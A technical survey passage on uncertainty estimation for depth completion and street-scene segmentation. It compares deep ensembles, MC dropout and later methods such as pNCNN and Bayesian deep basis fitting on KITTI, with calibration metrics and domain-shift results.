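No scoring formula can make up for missing labels. On KITTI, 16% of the pixels have reference depths. If a network's 90% intervals cover 90% of those depths, coverage over the whole image could still lie anywhere between 14% and 98%, depending on the other 84% of the pixels.

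## Training on rendered scenes and testing on real streets

In 2019, Gustafsson and colleagues combined depth completion and street-scene segmentation into a single test of uncertainty estimates. They trained networks only on rendered scenes and measured how good the networks' uncertainty estimates were on real streets. They compared ensembles and MC dropout, then the two most widely used methods for large networks, and recommended ensembles as the default because they did better on both tasks. Both networks are now outdated, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but researchers have since compared new methods against those scores.

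Earlier comparisons were narrower. Kendall and Gal tested only MC dropout and judged its uncertainty maps mostly by eye. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced ensembles for estimating uncertainty in 2017 and found them generally better than MC dropout, but on fairly small networks and datasets. In 2018, Ilg and colleagues compared an ensemble of eight networks with eight dropout runs on optical flow, but scored only how well the uncertainty estimates ranked the errors. Gustafsson and colleagues scored both ranking and calibration, varied the number of runs and repeated every experiment.

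### Several predictions for one image

An ensemble starts as M copies of one network design, each with different random parameters. Engineers train every copy separately on the same data with the same loss, and the copies end up with different parameters. To process an image, engineers run all M networks and combine the outputs.

MC dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a common way to stop a network from memorising its training data. It sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each training step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but MC dropout leaves it on and runs the same image through the network M times. Each run zeroes a different random set of values, so the outputs differ.

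For depth, each run i gives a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². The M bell curves together form a mixture, and Gustafsson and colleagues replace it with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance:

μ̂ = (1/M) · Σ μᵢ

σ̂² = (1/M) · Σ [ (μᵢ − μ̂)² + σᵢ² ]

If one ensemble member predicts 20 metres and another 22, each with σ = 1 metre, the combined mean is 21 metres. The combined variance is 2 square metres, 1 from each member's own variance and 1 from the spread of their predictions around the mean, so σ̂ is about 1.4 metres. The 95% interval runs from 18.2 to 23.8 metres, compared with 18 to 22 metres for the first member alone.

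At object edges, the combined Gaussian can peak in empty space, as a single network's can. If one member puts the cyclist's shoulder at 30 metres and another at 45, the combined Gaussian peaks at 37.5 metres, but its σ̂ of at least 7.5 metres still marks the pixel as unreliable.

The number of runs, M, also affects the size of σ̂. With M = 1 there is no disagreement term, only the aleatoric part. If the runs are independent, the disagreement term averages half of its final value with two runs, 88% with eight and 94% with 16. Adding runs therefore widens the intervals, but by less each time.

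For classes, the method averages the members' softmax probabilities. If one member gives 95% to road and 5% to pavement, and another gives 40% and 60%, the average is 67.5% road. Each member's confidence in its own top class was 95% and 60%, or 77.5% on average. The confidence of the averaged prediction can never exceed the members' average confidence, and it is lower wherever the members choose different classes.

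### Why random starts might matter

Gustafsson and colleagues attribute the success of ensembles to the shape of the posterior, the probability distribution over parameter settings given the training data. For deep networks, the posterior has many separate peaks. Training moves the parameters to one nearby peak, so networks with different random starts will probably reach different peaks. Even a small ensemble can therefore represent several quite different explanations of the training data. MC dropout instead varies the parameters around the one solution that training found.

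On this view an ensemble approximates Bayesian inference, although its inventors presented it as an alternative. Averaging M trained networks uses the same formula as averaging M samples from the posterior. Ideally, the trained networks' parameters would be distributed exactly according to the posterior, but ordinary training does not ensure this.

### Two toy problems with a reference answer

On small problems, researchers can compare these approximations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which comes close to the right answer. HMC draws parameter settings from the posterior by simulating their movement, like that of a ball rolling over a hilly surface. Researchers regard it as the gold standard, but it is far too slow for large networks.

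One problem was the noisy sine curve. The other had two classes of points in a plane, 520 of each, all inside one rectangle. The networks had two hidden layers of ten units. Gustafsson and colleagues measured how far each method's predictions were from those of HMC, over a region that extended well beyond the training data. They trained 1,024 networks on each problem, enough for 128 separate ensembles of eight.

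Ensembles came closer to HMC than MC dropout did. They also beat SGLD and SGHMC, two methods that add random noise to ordinary training and collect parameter settings along the way, but this lead depended on the training recipe. When the ensembles used a simpler optimiser, SGLD and SGHMC did better on the sine curve after training 256 times as long as one ensemble member. When SGLD and SGHMC trained 64 times as long, matching the total training time of an ensemble of 64, the ensembles did better again.

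The distance measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and is not symmetric. If HMC and a method give the same mean at some point, the divergence is 0.9 when HMC gives σ = 2 and the method gives σ = 0.5, but 6.1 when those values are swapped. The measure therefore penalizes excessive caution far more than overconfidence, although overconfidence matters more in a car. A good score on the toy problems is thus weak evidence that a method avoids overconfidence.

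### How the street-scene tests worked

For depth, the study used a 26-million-parameter network published by Ma, Cavalheiro and Karaman. It first processes the photograph and the lidar points separately, then joins the two. An encoder condenses the result into increasingly coarse grids, and a decoder expands it back to full size. For segmentation, the study used DeepLabv3, which computes class scores on a grid with an eighth of the image's resolution and interpolates between them. A pedestrian 16 pixels wide spans only two cells.

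| | Depth completion | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ResNet34 (34 layers) | ResNet101 (101 layers) |
| Starting parameters | All random | Encoder pretrained on ImageNet, the rest random |
| Training of each ensemble member | 40,000 steps of 4 image crops | 40,000 steps of 8 image crops |
| Training of each dropout network | 40,000 steps | 60,000 steps |
| Dropout | Half of the values, in 7 places | Half of the values, in 4 places |
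| Ensemble members trained | 33 | 26 |
| Dropout networks trained | 16 | 8 |
| Largest M | 32 | 16 |

The depth training set had 18,930 images but only 1,893 distinct frames, each in ten versions. The frames came from four of the five Virtual KITTI videos, because Gustafsson and colleagues held back the other one for validation. Each network trained for 40,000 steps with four crops per step, or only about eight and a half passes through the set.

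To see how much the results depended on chance, the researchers drew ensembles repeatedly from their pool of trained networks. For depth, they drew 16 ensembles at each size from 2 to 16 and four ensembles of 32. For segmentation, they drew eight at each size. The ensembles overlap, so they vary less than newly trained ones would. For example, any two ensembles of 32 from a pool of 33 share at least 31 networks.

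### Depth: opposite trends in calibration

Ensembles ranked the depth errors on real KITTI images better than MC dropout at every M. AUSE, the ranking score, was between roughly 0.05 and 0.10 for both methods, and as M grew it improved at a similar rate for both.

The methods differed more clearly in AUCE, which measures whether the intervals have the right width. As M grew, AUCE steadily improved for ensembles and worsened for MC dropout. All values were below about 0.24, on a scale that ends at 0.5. A network with Gaussian errors would score 0.24 if its σ were 2.3 times too small or too large.

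More samples make σ̂ larger, as the variance formula shows, and usually make the averaged prediction more accurate. Both effects raise the share of reference depths inside the intervals, so if calibration got worse with more samples, the dropout intervals were probably already too wide for most pixels. For a vehicle, intervals that are too wide would be safer than intervals that are too narrow, though they could cause needless braking. The same two effects would explain why ensembles improved if their members were overconfident to begin with.

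### Segmentation: from overconfident to slightly cautious

On Cityscapes, both methods improved on every score as M grew, and ensembles generally improved faster. ECE, the gap between confidence and accuracy, changed the most. A single network was clearly overconfident. Adding ensemble members reduced ECE sharply until it levelled off, and by then the ensemble was slightly underconfident. MC dropout stopped improving while still somewhat overconfident.

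The other gains were small. Gustafsson and colleagues report mIoU values of about 40% to 44% for all methods and all M, against 76% for the same network trained on Cityscapes. Domain shift lowered mIoU by more than 30 points, and combining up to 16 runs raised it by at most four. AUSE ranged from about 0.20 to 0.26, so averaging improved the ranking of errors by no more than about a quarter.

A fixed correction to a single network might achieve part of the gain in calibration. Averaging lowers confidence, so it improves ECE for almost any overconfident network, and training on rendered images makes overconfidence likely. The study didn't test whether one network would do as well if its σ were multiplied by a constant or its class probabilities were evened out by a fixed amount. Multiplying σ by a constant wouldn't change the ranking of depth pixels by uncertainty, so the better AUSE of ensembles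 is stronger evidence that several networks provide information that one lacks.

### Several shifts at once

Moving from rendered to real data changed many things at once, including the look of the images and, for depth completion, the lidar input. In training, the points were a random sample of the pixels within 80 metres, while KITTI's points lie in lines and leave the top of the image empty. The rendered distances were also all exact, while Uhrig and colleagues classed 1.6% of the points in a raw KITTI scan as outliers. A network trained only on exact points has no chance to learn that an input distance can be wrong.

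Any of these changes could have caused much of the error on real streets. Researchers could separate their effects by arranging the rendered points in lidar-like lines, or by adding wrong points, and measuring how much the errors on KITTI fall. Gustafsson and colleagues changed everything at once, so their scores don't show which kind of shift an ensemble helps with.

The study aimed at robustness to unfamiliar weather and places, but its depth networks had seen rendered fog and heavy rain in training, and the researchers tested them on real streets in mostly sunny weather. The streets were not very unfamiliar either, because Virtual KITTI copies KITTI videos. Going from clear weather to fog is a different problem from going from rendered to real scenes, because fog hides parts of the scene but leaves the style of the photograph and the pattern of the lidar lines largely unchanged. Ensembles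 may well beat MC dropout in real fog too, but this experiment is only indirect evidence of that.

### A lightly tuned opponent

MC dropout has more settings than an ensemble: where to put the dropout layers, how many values to drop, and how long to train. In the street-scene tests, the researchers copied the placement from earlier papers and dropped half of the values throughout. They compared dropout rates only on the toy problems, where 20% worked best for the sine curve and 10% for the two-class problem. They also tried 50% on the two-class problem, and it did worse.

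Training time may also have mattered. The dropout networks trained twice as long as ensemble members on the toy problems and one and a half times as long for segmentation, but both trained for 40,000 steps on depth. Depth is also the task on which MC dropout's calibration got worse. A longer schedule or a lower rate might have changed that.

Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning could close the gap on individual tasks, but they argue that ensembles work without it. This is a fair practical reason to choose ensembles, but it doesn't show that MC dropout is worse when well tuned. Both methods need extra computation at run time, and they point out that an ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training, although engineers can train its members in parallel.

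### The objection about depth accuracy

Eldesokey, Felsberg and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware CNNs for Depth Completion*, accept that both methods produced good uncertainty maps but object that the accuracy of the predicted depth was "severely degraded" compared with the original network. The RMSE in the 2019 study was between about 2,000 and 2,500 millimetres, whereas Eldesokey and colleagues list 954 millimetres on KITTI's test set for a version of the same network that uses only lidar.

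Gustafsson and colleagues go too far in concluding that ensembles and MC dropout are unsuitable for depth completion in practice, because their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the training data. The original network was trained on real KITTI recordings, while the 2019 networks were trained on rendered scenes, for fewer steps and with smaller batches. The gap on segmentation is similar, but its cause is clearer, because DeepLabv3 lost more than 30 points of mIoU when trained on rendered images instead of real ones. For depth, Gustafsson and colleagues give no reference result with real training data, so the separate effects of domain shift and short training remain unknown.

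The rival network in the 2020 paper is a single small network that estimates its own uncertainty, and its AUSE of 0.053 beat that of an ensemble of 32. But it too was trained on real KITTI data, so the result doesn't show that it would rank errors better after the same shift.

Low accuracy still matters when interpreting the 2019 results. A network with an RMSE above 2 metres makes many large mistakes, and some are easy to spot because they are at object edges or far away. An ensemble that ranks these errors well may rank errors less well for a network with an RMSE of 0.7 metres, whose remaining errors are rarer and perhaps subtler.

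### Later evidence on the random starts

According to the explanation by modes, ensembles work because their members start in different places, so they should help less when all members start from the same pretrained network. The 2019 segmentation ensembles partly met this condition, since every member began with the same pretrained encoder and only the remaining layers started from random values, but they still improved calibration.

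*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) made a larger comparison of ensembles, MC dropout and several other approximations, using six datasets with natural shifts, such as wildlife photographs from new camera sites and satellite images from later years. It measured calibration with a signed version of ECE, which is negative for overconfident networks and positive for overcautious ones. On the three image classification tasks, all networks started from pretrained parameters. Ensembles of convolutional networks were still much more accurate and much better calibrated than single networks, even when only the last layers had different starting values.

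On two text tasks, however, ensembles of transformers were no more accurate than single networks and almost never better calibrated. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that members that start close together converge to the same solution. Both tasks used the same small language network, so the failure could be specific to it. Ensembles for driving could still have the same problem, because many newer segmentation systems also start from one large pretrained transformer.

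Their results also support the suspicion that ensembles mostly just lower confidence. The ensembles were almost always less overconfident than single networks, but combining networks that were already fairly well calibrated tended to produce an underconfident ensemble. The slight underconfidence of the 2019 segmentation ensembles fits this pattern.

On small photographs with added noise, blur and artificial weather, MC dropout's predictions were closer to HMC's than an ensemble's were, contrary to the results on the 2019 toy problems. An ensemble covers several peaks of the posterior but represents each by a single point, while MC dropout covers only one peak but captures some of its width. On this test, width apparently mattered more than the number of peaks. The best approximations captured both by combining several networks and applying a single-peak method to each. Seligmann and colleagues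 note that the HMC reference is open to doubt because its separate runs agreed poorly with each other. A good match to the posterior also doesn't guarantee good calibration, since ensembles were better calibrated than MC dropout on the image classification tasks.

### Prediction intervals under other shifts

Depth completion is a regression problem, but only one of the six tasks in that comparison involved regression. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) addresses this gap with a benchmark of eight image regression datasets, none of them from driving. In each, a ResNet34 network predicts one number from a small image. The main score is how often an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time does contain it.

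The researchers compared a single Gaussian network, ensembles of five networks, quantile regression (which predicts the ends of the interval directly) and conformal prediction (which adds a fixed margin, based on past errors, around each prediction). Before using the test images, they adjusted each method on validation images that resembled the training data, widening or narrowing all its intervals by a fixed amount until exactly 90% contained the true value.

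| Quantity predicted | Shift from training to test images | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cells, rendered | None | Close to 90% for all methods |
| Number of cells, rendered | 50–150 cells, then 1–200 | About 59% for the Gaussian ensemble |
| Wealth of a region, from satellite images | Other African countries | 82–89% |
| Size of a brain tumour | Other scans from the same collection | 82–89% |
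| Volume of a heart chamber | Contracted hearts, then filled ones | 60–80% |
| Size of a skin lesion | Austria, then Australia | About 82% at best |
| Area of cell nuclei | Other hospitals | 55–70% for most methods |
| Area of buildings, from aerial images | US cities, then rural Europe | About 81% at best |

No method reached 90% coverage on any of the six real datasets, and coverage fell at each step as the shift in cell numbers grew. Ensembles had the best overall results, consistent with the 2019 ranking, but an ensemble is not reliable if its 90% intervals miss the true value four times in ten.

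Conformal prediction mathematically guarantees that at least 90% of its intervals will contain the true value if the test images come from the same source as the images used to set the margin. Domain shift violates this condition, and conformal intervals were also overconfident on many of the datasets. The 2023 study warns that such guarantees can create a false sense of security.

Rejecting unfamiliar images helped much less on real data than on rendered data. The researchers modelled the distribution of the network's internal features on the training images and rejected any test image whose features looked too unusual. On the shifted, rendered cell images, this raised the coverage of a single Gaussian network from about 54% to 89%, but it rejected almost half of the images. On the real heart images, it rejected 29%, and coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. The researchers could not explain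 the difference, though they suspect that real images need a better model of what is familiar. For driving, this means success on rendered shifts, which are easy to produce, may not carry over to real ones.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) supports the same conclusion outside computer vision. It tested prediction intervals on seven engineering datasets at three levels of shift. Without shift, ensembles and MC dropout covered 96% of the true values on average and at least 92% on every dataset. Coverage declined under mild shift and collapsed under severe shift. At the most severe level, only methods that could abstain from predicting maintained their target coverage.

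An ensemble can become more confident on shifted data. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), which studies a less resource-intensive relative of ensembles, also tests ordinary ensembles on three tabular classification tasks. Their epistemic uncertainty rose under shift on all three, as theory predicts, but their total uncertainty rose on only one. On the census dataset Adult, total uncertainty fell from 0.291 to 0.253 because aleatoric uncertainty dropped by 0.042 while epistemic uncertainty rose by only 0.004. The shifted records may have been easier to classify. A car that relied on the total uncertainty of such an ensemble to detect unfamiliar surroundings would have received no warning, although the ensemble's members disagreed more than before.

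## Experiments on depth completion

Depth completion networks have become much more accurate since the 2019 comparison of ensembles and MC dropout, in which every network had an RMSE of about two metres or more on KITTI. In late November 2026 the best entry on KITTI's leaderboard had an RMSE of 676 millimetres. Work on the networks' uncertainty has moved more slowly. Most of the recent networks either output no uncertainty estimate or compute a confidence map that only the network itself uses. Much of the direct evidence about uncertainty estimates on driving data still comes from two fairly small networks published in 2020 and 2021.

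### Combining the photograph with the lidar points

The simplest design, early fusion, adds the sparse depth map to the three colour channels as a fourth channel and feeds all four to one network. The first layers then have to handle a channel that is almost entirely empty.

Gregorek, Pegios and colleagues (2026), in *Need for Speed*, measured how much it matters where lidar points enter a network. They adapted Marigold, a foundation model that generates depth maps from photographs, to accept the points. The RMSE on KITTI was 2.7 to 2.9 metres when the raw points entered at the start, alongside the photograph, and 1.8 metres when plain interpolation first filled the gaps between them. It was 1.5 metres when the raw points entered only in the final stage, which expands the network's internal grid to a full-size map.

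Many networks add a repair stage called spatial propagation. NLSPN, from 2020, is a typical example. It predicts a first depth map, a confidence for each pixel and a set of weights that link each pixel to a few others. It then replaces each depth several times over with a weighted average:

new dᵢ = wᵢᵢ · dᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ · dⱼ, summing over the linked pixels j.

Suppose a pixel on the cyclist's shoulder starts at 37.5 metres, halfway between the rider and the house. It has a weight of 0.25 on itself and 0.25 on each of three pixels on the rider's back, all at 30 metres. One round moves it to 31.9 metres and three rounds to 30.1. The network can link pixels that aren't adjacent, so it can choose ones on the same object. The confidence reduces the influence of pixels whose first depth is probably wrong.

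NLSPN works well. Qu, Liu and Taylor (2021), in *Bayesian Deep Basis Fitting for Depth Completion with Uncertainty*, list it with an error of 742 millimetres on KITTI's test set, and the best entry six years later has an error only 9% lower. They also point out that NLSPN's confidence is uncalibrated and has no use outside the network.

### Networks that have never trained on KITTI

NLSPN had an error of 742 millimetres on KITTI after training on that dataset. Gregorek and colleagues report an error of 2,076 millimetres on KITTI for the same design without that training. Researchers call a test on a dataset the model did not train on zero-shot, and since about 2024 much of the research has aimed at good zero-shot results.

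*OMNI-DC* (Zuo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trains a single network on 573,000 rendered images of rooms, landscapes and streets, with many simulated patterns of depth points. Like its predecessor OGNI-DC, the network predicts how much the depth changes from each pixel to the next. A least-squares solver then finds the depth map that best fits both these changes and the lidar points.

If each predicted change has an independent error with variance σ², a pixel n steps from the nearest lidar point has an error variance of n · σ². With an error of 5 centimetres per step, the depth is off by about 10 centimetres after 4 steps and 50 centimetres after 100. OMNI-DC therefore also predicts changes on maps of half and quarter resolution, which cuts the 100 steps to 25. Zuo and colleagues use the formula only to justify this design, although it would be a natural starting point for an uncertainty estimate.

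Other systems start from a foundation model that estimates depth from a photograph alone. *Large Depth Completion Model from Sparse Observations*, published in 2026, uses Depth Anything V2, which recovers the shape of a scene but not its scale in metres. A solver first combines that shape with the lidar points into a coarse depth map. A second network then refines the map and outputs three-dimensional coordinates for every pixel. With simulated lidar scans on KITTI, the average relative error was 3.3% for the coarse map and 1.9% after refinement. When the second network received the raw points instead of the coarse map, the error was 2.1%, so the foundation model's shape added little there. It helped far more on the indoor dataset iBims-1, where the error fell from 2.9% to 1.8%.

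Marigold-DC uses a diffusion model to turn random noise into a depth map in 50 steps, while pulling the map towards the lidar points. Gregorek and colleagues built Marigold-SSD, which moves that computation into training and needs only one step to produce a map.

TabDepth is not trained for depth completion. *Depth Completion as In-Context Tabular Regression* (Anudeep, 2026) treats an image as a table with a row for every pixel. The columns hold the pixel's position and features computed from the photograph, and rows with a lidar measurement also contain the measured depth. A model pretrained only on artificial tables predicts the missing depths. It returns a probability distribution for each pixel, and TabDepth uses the median as its depth estimate.

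### KITTI results in late 2026

Apart from the leaderboard's 676 millimetres, published results differ sharply depending on whether the network was trained on KITTI. DFU, a 2024 network that fills the gaps in the depth map with a fixed rule and learns to refine the result, is the most accurate of the KITTI-trained networks that Zuo and colleagues compare.

| Network | Trained on KITTI | RMSE | How the score was obtained |
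|---|---|---|---|
| DFU | Yes | 713 mm | Validation images |
| NLSPN | Yes | 742 mm | Test images |
| OGNI-DC | Yes | 750 mm | Validation images |
| OMNI-DC | No | 1,191 mm | Validation images |
| TabDepth | No, but two settings chosen on KITTI | 1,320 mm | 749 images, suspect lidar points removed |
| Marigold-DC, ten runs | No | 1,465 mm | Validation images, lidar outliers removed |
| Marigold-SSD | No | 1,496 mm | Validation images, lidar outliers removed |
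| Marigold-DC, one run | No | 1,676 mm | Validation images, lidar outliers removed |
| Large Depth Completion Model | No | 1,911 mm | Average over many simulated point patterns |
| OMNI-DC | No | 2,302 mm | Average over many simulated point patterns |

The last two rows can be compared only with each other, because many of the simulated patterns are much sparser than KITTI's lidar. The Large Depth Completion Model has a 17% lower error than OMNI-DC on the simulated patterns, and it is probably the strongest zero-shot system in the table.

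OMNI-DC and Marigold-SSD are zero-shot on KITTI only in the sense that they were not trained on real KITTI images. Both were trained on versions of Virtual KITTI, which contains rendered copies of streets from some KITTI videos.

### A confidence for every lidar point

Eldesokey and colleagues designed their 2020 network, pNCNN, around uncertainty. It has 670,000 parameters and receives only lidar points, without a photograph. Its basic operation, normalized convolution, extends the filter that Uhrig and colleagues proposed for sparse depth maps. Each measurement now has a confidence c as well as a filter weight a:

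estimate = Σ a · c · y / Σ a · c.

Suppose a pixel on the cyclist has three measured neighbours with equal filter weights, at 30, 30 and 45 metres. The third beam hit the house, but its point is projected onto the cyclist in the image. If all three confidences are 1, the estimate is 35 metres. If the third confidence is 0.1 instead, the estimate is 30.7 metres.

No dataset has labels for these confidences. Eldesokey and colleagues put a small network in front of the filters to assign them, and trained it through the depth error alone. If a point makes the output worse, training lowers the confidence of points like it. A second small network, placed after the filters, estimates a noise variance σ² for each pixel from the remaining confidence. The predicted variance is

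s = σ² / Σ a · c,

so it grows where few trustworthy measurements are nearby. Training uses the Gaussian likelihood loss, with s as the variance.

The table compares the network with the 2019 ensembles. The AUSE of the exponential variant comes from Qu and colleagues. This variant handles outliers better because of a change to the loss.

| Method | Parameters | Training data | RMSE | AUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
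| Input confidences only, no variance | 330,000 | Real KITTI | 954 mm | 0.70 |
| pNCNN | 670,000 | Real KITTI | 1,238 mm | 0.055 |
| pNCNN, exponential variant | 670,000 | Real KITTI | 960 mm | 0.065 |
| Ensembles of 1 to 32 networks | 26 million each | Rendered scenes | about 2,000–2,500 mm | about 0.05–0.10 |

The RMSE values in the first and third rows come from the test set. The second row is for a version trained on part of the data and scored on validation images. The fully trained version's AUSE of 0.053 was better than that of the ensemble of 32, though the two were trained on different data.

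The comparison within the small networks is cleaner because the first and third rows have almost the same RMSE, but their AUSE differs by a factor of ten. The first network also propagates a confidence to every output pixel. That confidence helps it predict depth but barely ranks the errors, so a confidence map that makes a network more accurate can still be a poor warning of large errors.

Removing parts of pNCNN supports the same conclusion. Without the learned input confidences, its RMSE rose from 1,238 to 1,540 millimetres, but its AUSE rose only from 0.055 to 0.058. Without the variance network, AUSE more than doubled to 0.123. Giving the variance network the predicted depth as an extra input left AUSE at 0.055, so the confidences already contained the useful information.

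Eldesokey and colleagues also trained four copies of pNCNN. Averaging their depths gave an RMSE of 1,287 millimetres, against 1,315 for the best single copy. Taking each pixel's depth from the most confident copy gave 1,261, so the confidences evidently carry some information about which copy is more accurate at a given pixel.

They didn't measure calibration, which AUSE ignores, so a vehicle couldn't use pNCNN's values as distances in metres without a further check.

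### Solving for the last layer in each image

Qu and colleagues start from an ordinary network that takes a photograph and lidar points as input, and change only its last layer. The rest of the network produces 63 values for each pixel, which they call depth bases, and the last layer computes the logarithm of the depth as a weighted sum of them. An ordinary network learns the weights in training and uses the same ones for every image, whereas Bayesian deep basis fitting (BDBF) fits new weights to each image's lidar points.

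The fit is a linear regression, so it has an exact solution. Let Φ be a table of the basis values at the lidar points, with a row per point, and z the logarithms of their distances. The weights then have a Gaussian distribution with covariance and mean

Σ = ( α Σ₀⁻¹ + β ΦᵀΦ )⁻¹

m = Σ ( α Σ₀⁻¹ m₀ + β Φᵀz ).

The prior on the weights has mean m₀ and covariance Σ₀, both computed over the training images. The number α sets how strongly the prior counts, and β is the inverse of the measurements' noise variance. A short iterative calculation on each image gives α and β. For a pixel with basis values φ, the predicted mean is mᵀφ and the variance is φᵀΣφ.

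A simplified case with a single basis function, equal to 1 everywhere, shows how uncertainty falls as points are added. If the prior variance is 1 and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, then β is 25 and the variance after N points is 1 / (1 + 25N). The standard deviation σ is therefore 1 with no points, about 0.1 with four and about 0.02 with a hundred. On a logarithmic depth scale, a σ of 0.1 is roughly 10% of the distance.

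The last of these values understates the uncertainty at a pixel. With a hundred points the weight is known to within 0.02, but single measurements still scatter by 0.2. Textbook Bayesian regression therefore adds the noise variance 1/β. Qu and colleagues leave it out and instead multiply all variances by one correction factor, which they take from the errors in the last round of training.

The published derivation of that factor appears to contain a mistake. It assumes that errors follow a Laplace distribution, which is more sharply peaked than a Gaussian, and aims for the squared error divided by the squared scale to average 1. For a Laplace distribution, this average is 2. Applied as written, the correction makes intervals about 1.4 times too wide, which is safer for a car than making them too narrow.

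On KITTI at half resolution, Qu and colleagues compared BDBF with three alternatives that use the same base network. One adds an output for the variance. Another treats five snapshots from a single training run as an ensemble. The third combines the two.

| Method | RMSE | Average absolute error | AUSE | AUCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output | 2.02 m | 0.90 m | 0.109 | 0.133 |
| Five snapshots | 1.66 m | 0.64 m | 0.272 | 0.161 |
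| Five snapshots with variance outputs | 1.78 m | 0.70 m | 0.092 | 0.105 |
| BDBF | 1.68 m | 0.36 m | 0.060 | 0.100 |

BDBF ranks errors clearly better than the other methods but is only slightly better calibrated. Snapshots are also a weaker baseline than an ensemble of separately trained networks, because they all come from one random initialization.

At full resolution, a larger version of BDBF had an RMSE of 877 millimetres and an AUSE of 0.057 on KITTI's validation images, close to pNCNN's. Its AUCE was 0.23. If the errors followed a Laplace distribution, that would mean intervals about 2.7 times too narrow or too wide on every pixel. So the most thoroughly tested uncertainty estimate in depth completion ranks KITTI's pixels well by error, but its estimates of the size of the error are far off.

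Qu and colleagues also trained on rendered streets from Virtual KITTI 2 and tested on real ones from KITTI. They report the best overall results for BDBF. The two scores can change very differently under this shift. For the five snapshots, AUSE was 0.27 after training on KITTI and 0.88 after training on Virtual KITTI 2, while AUCE was 0.161 in both cases.

BDBF is strongest on sparse input. The next test used rendered scenes from Virtual KITTI 2. The researchers trained all networks with 500 depth points per image, then reduced the number to 50.

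| Method | RMSE, 500 points | RMSE, 50 points | AUCE, 500 points | AUCE, 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output | 5.80 m | 9.43 m | 0.095 | 0.275 |
| Five snapshots with variance outputs | 5.57 m | 9.40 m | 0.036 | 0.188 |
| BDBF | 4.99 m | 8.44 m | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| BDBF, points used only in the fit | 5.64 m | 7.79 m | 0.015 | 0.012 |

All four lost accuracy, but BDBF's intervals widened by about the right amount, because each missing point removes a term from the formula for Σ and so increases the variance. A variance output is learned from errors made with 500 points and has no similar mechanism for adjusting when 450 of them are removed.

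The effect has a limit. With no points, the last version in the table had an RMSE of 9.6 metres and an AUCE of 0.264. It relied entirely on the weights typical of the training images, which gave too little information about how large its errors could be.

### Loss functions that discount difficult pixels

Several networks estimate uncertainty mainly to become more accurate. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Depth Completion with Uncertainty-Driven Loss Functions*, start from the observation that KITTI's reference depths contain errors, and that a squared loss forces a network to spend much of its training on them. Their network predicts a depth x̂ and a value s = log σ² for each pixel, and minimises

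e⁻ˢ · (x̂ − x)² + 2s,

where x is the reference depth. As in the Gaussian likelihood loss, a pixel's error counts less where s is large. The only difference is the factor 2, which comes from Jeffreys' prior, an assumption that favours small σ.

Because of this factor, the paper's loss is lowest when σ² equals half the expected squared error, whereas the Gaussian loss is lowest when σ² equals the full expected squared error. A network that minimises the paper's loss perfectly therefore predicts a σ about 0.7 times the correct one, and its 68% intervals would cover about 52% of the true depths.

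Zhu and colleagues trained a second network to correct the first depth map. They did not need calibrated intervals because they used the uncertainty map only to weight this network's loss, giving more weight to errors at pixels with high s. These pixels lie mostly at object edges and on distant surfaces. The table shows the effect of each step on KITTI's validation images.

| Version | Average absolute error | RMSE |
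|---|---|---|
| Ordinary squared loss | 211 mm | 792 mm |
| Gaussian uncertainty loss | 204 mm | 791 mm |
| With Jeffreys' prior | 205 mm | 784 mm |
| With the second network | 187 mm | 834 mm |
| With the second network and a mixed loss | 195 mm | 787 mm |

The second network lowered the average error by 9% and raised the RMSE by 6%. It improved typical pixels but did worse on the worst ones, which are the most dangerous for a driving system. The mixed loss reversed most of the increase in RMSE. According to Zhu and colleagues, engineers can delete the parts that predict uncertainty after training, which shows that the estimate matters little to the finished product.

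OMNI-DC similarly predicts a scale b for each pixel. Zuo and colleagues add a Laplace likelihood to its loss so that large holes in the depth input don't dominate training. They found that this loss alone made the network worse at handling wrong input points, because it could reduce the penalty for its errors by predicting a large b. Adding an ordinary absolute-error loss fixed this.

### Which confidence maps have been checked

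Few designers publish any score for the uncertainty that their network computes.

| Network | Estimate | Use | Published check of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLSPN, 2020 | Confidence per pixel | Weights the repeated averaging | None, and uncalibrated according to Qu and colleagues |
| pNCNN, 2020 | Variance per pixel | Output | AUSE |
| BDBF, 2021 | Variance per pixel | Output | AUSE, AUCE and likelihood |
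| Zhu and colleagues' network, 2021 | Variance per pixel | Weights the loss in both training stages | Accuracy of the depth only |
| OMNI-DC, 2024 | Confidence per lidar point, scale per pixel | Discounts wrong points and weights the loss | Accuracy of the depth only |
| Large Depth Completion Model, 2026 | None in its training loss | – | – |
| Marigold-SSD, 2026 | None | – | – |
| TabDepth, 2026 | Full distribution per pixel | Median becomes the depth | RMSE of the median in its comparisons |

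Of the two diffusion systems, Marigold-DC starts from random noise, so ten runs give ten different maps. Combining them reduces its RMSE on KITTI from 1,676 to 1,465 millimetres, and their spread could serve as an uncertainty estimate, much as it does in MC dropout. Marigold-SSD replaces the noise with zeros and always returns the same map. This change makes it about 66 times faster than one run of Marigold-DC, but it also removes the spread.

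TabDepth looks like the most promising candidate for a proper test. It gives a distribution with every prediction without extra computation, and its underlying model was trained on a likelihood loss. However, that training used artificial tables with independent rows, and neighbouring pixels in a street scene are far from independent.

### Fewer lidar lines, and more

Cheaper lidars have fewer beams. Researchers imitate them by keeping only some of the 64 lines in a KITTI scan. The networks that do best with all 64 lines lose the most:

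| Network | Trained on KITTI | RMSE, 64 lines | RMSE, 8 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFU | Yes | 713 mm | 3,269 mm |
| OGNI-DC | Yes | 750 mm | 2,363 mm |
| Depth Prompting | Yes | 1,078 mm | 1,791 mm |
| OMNI-DC | No | 1,191 mm | 2,058 mm |
| TabDepth | No | 1,320 mm | 2,990 mm |

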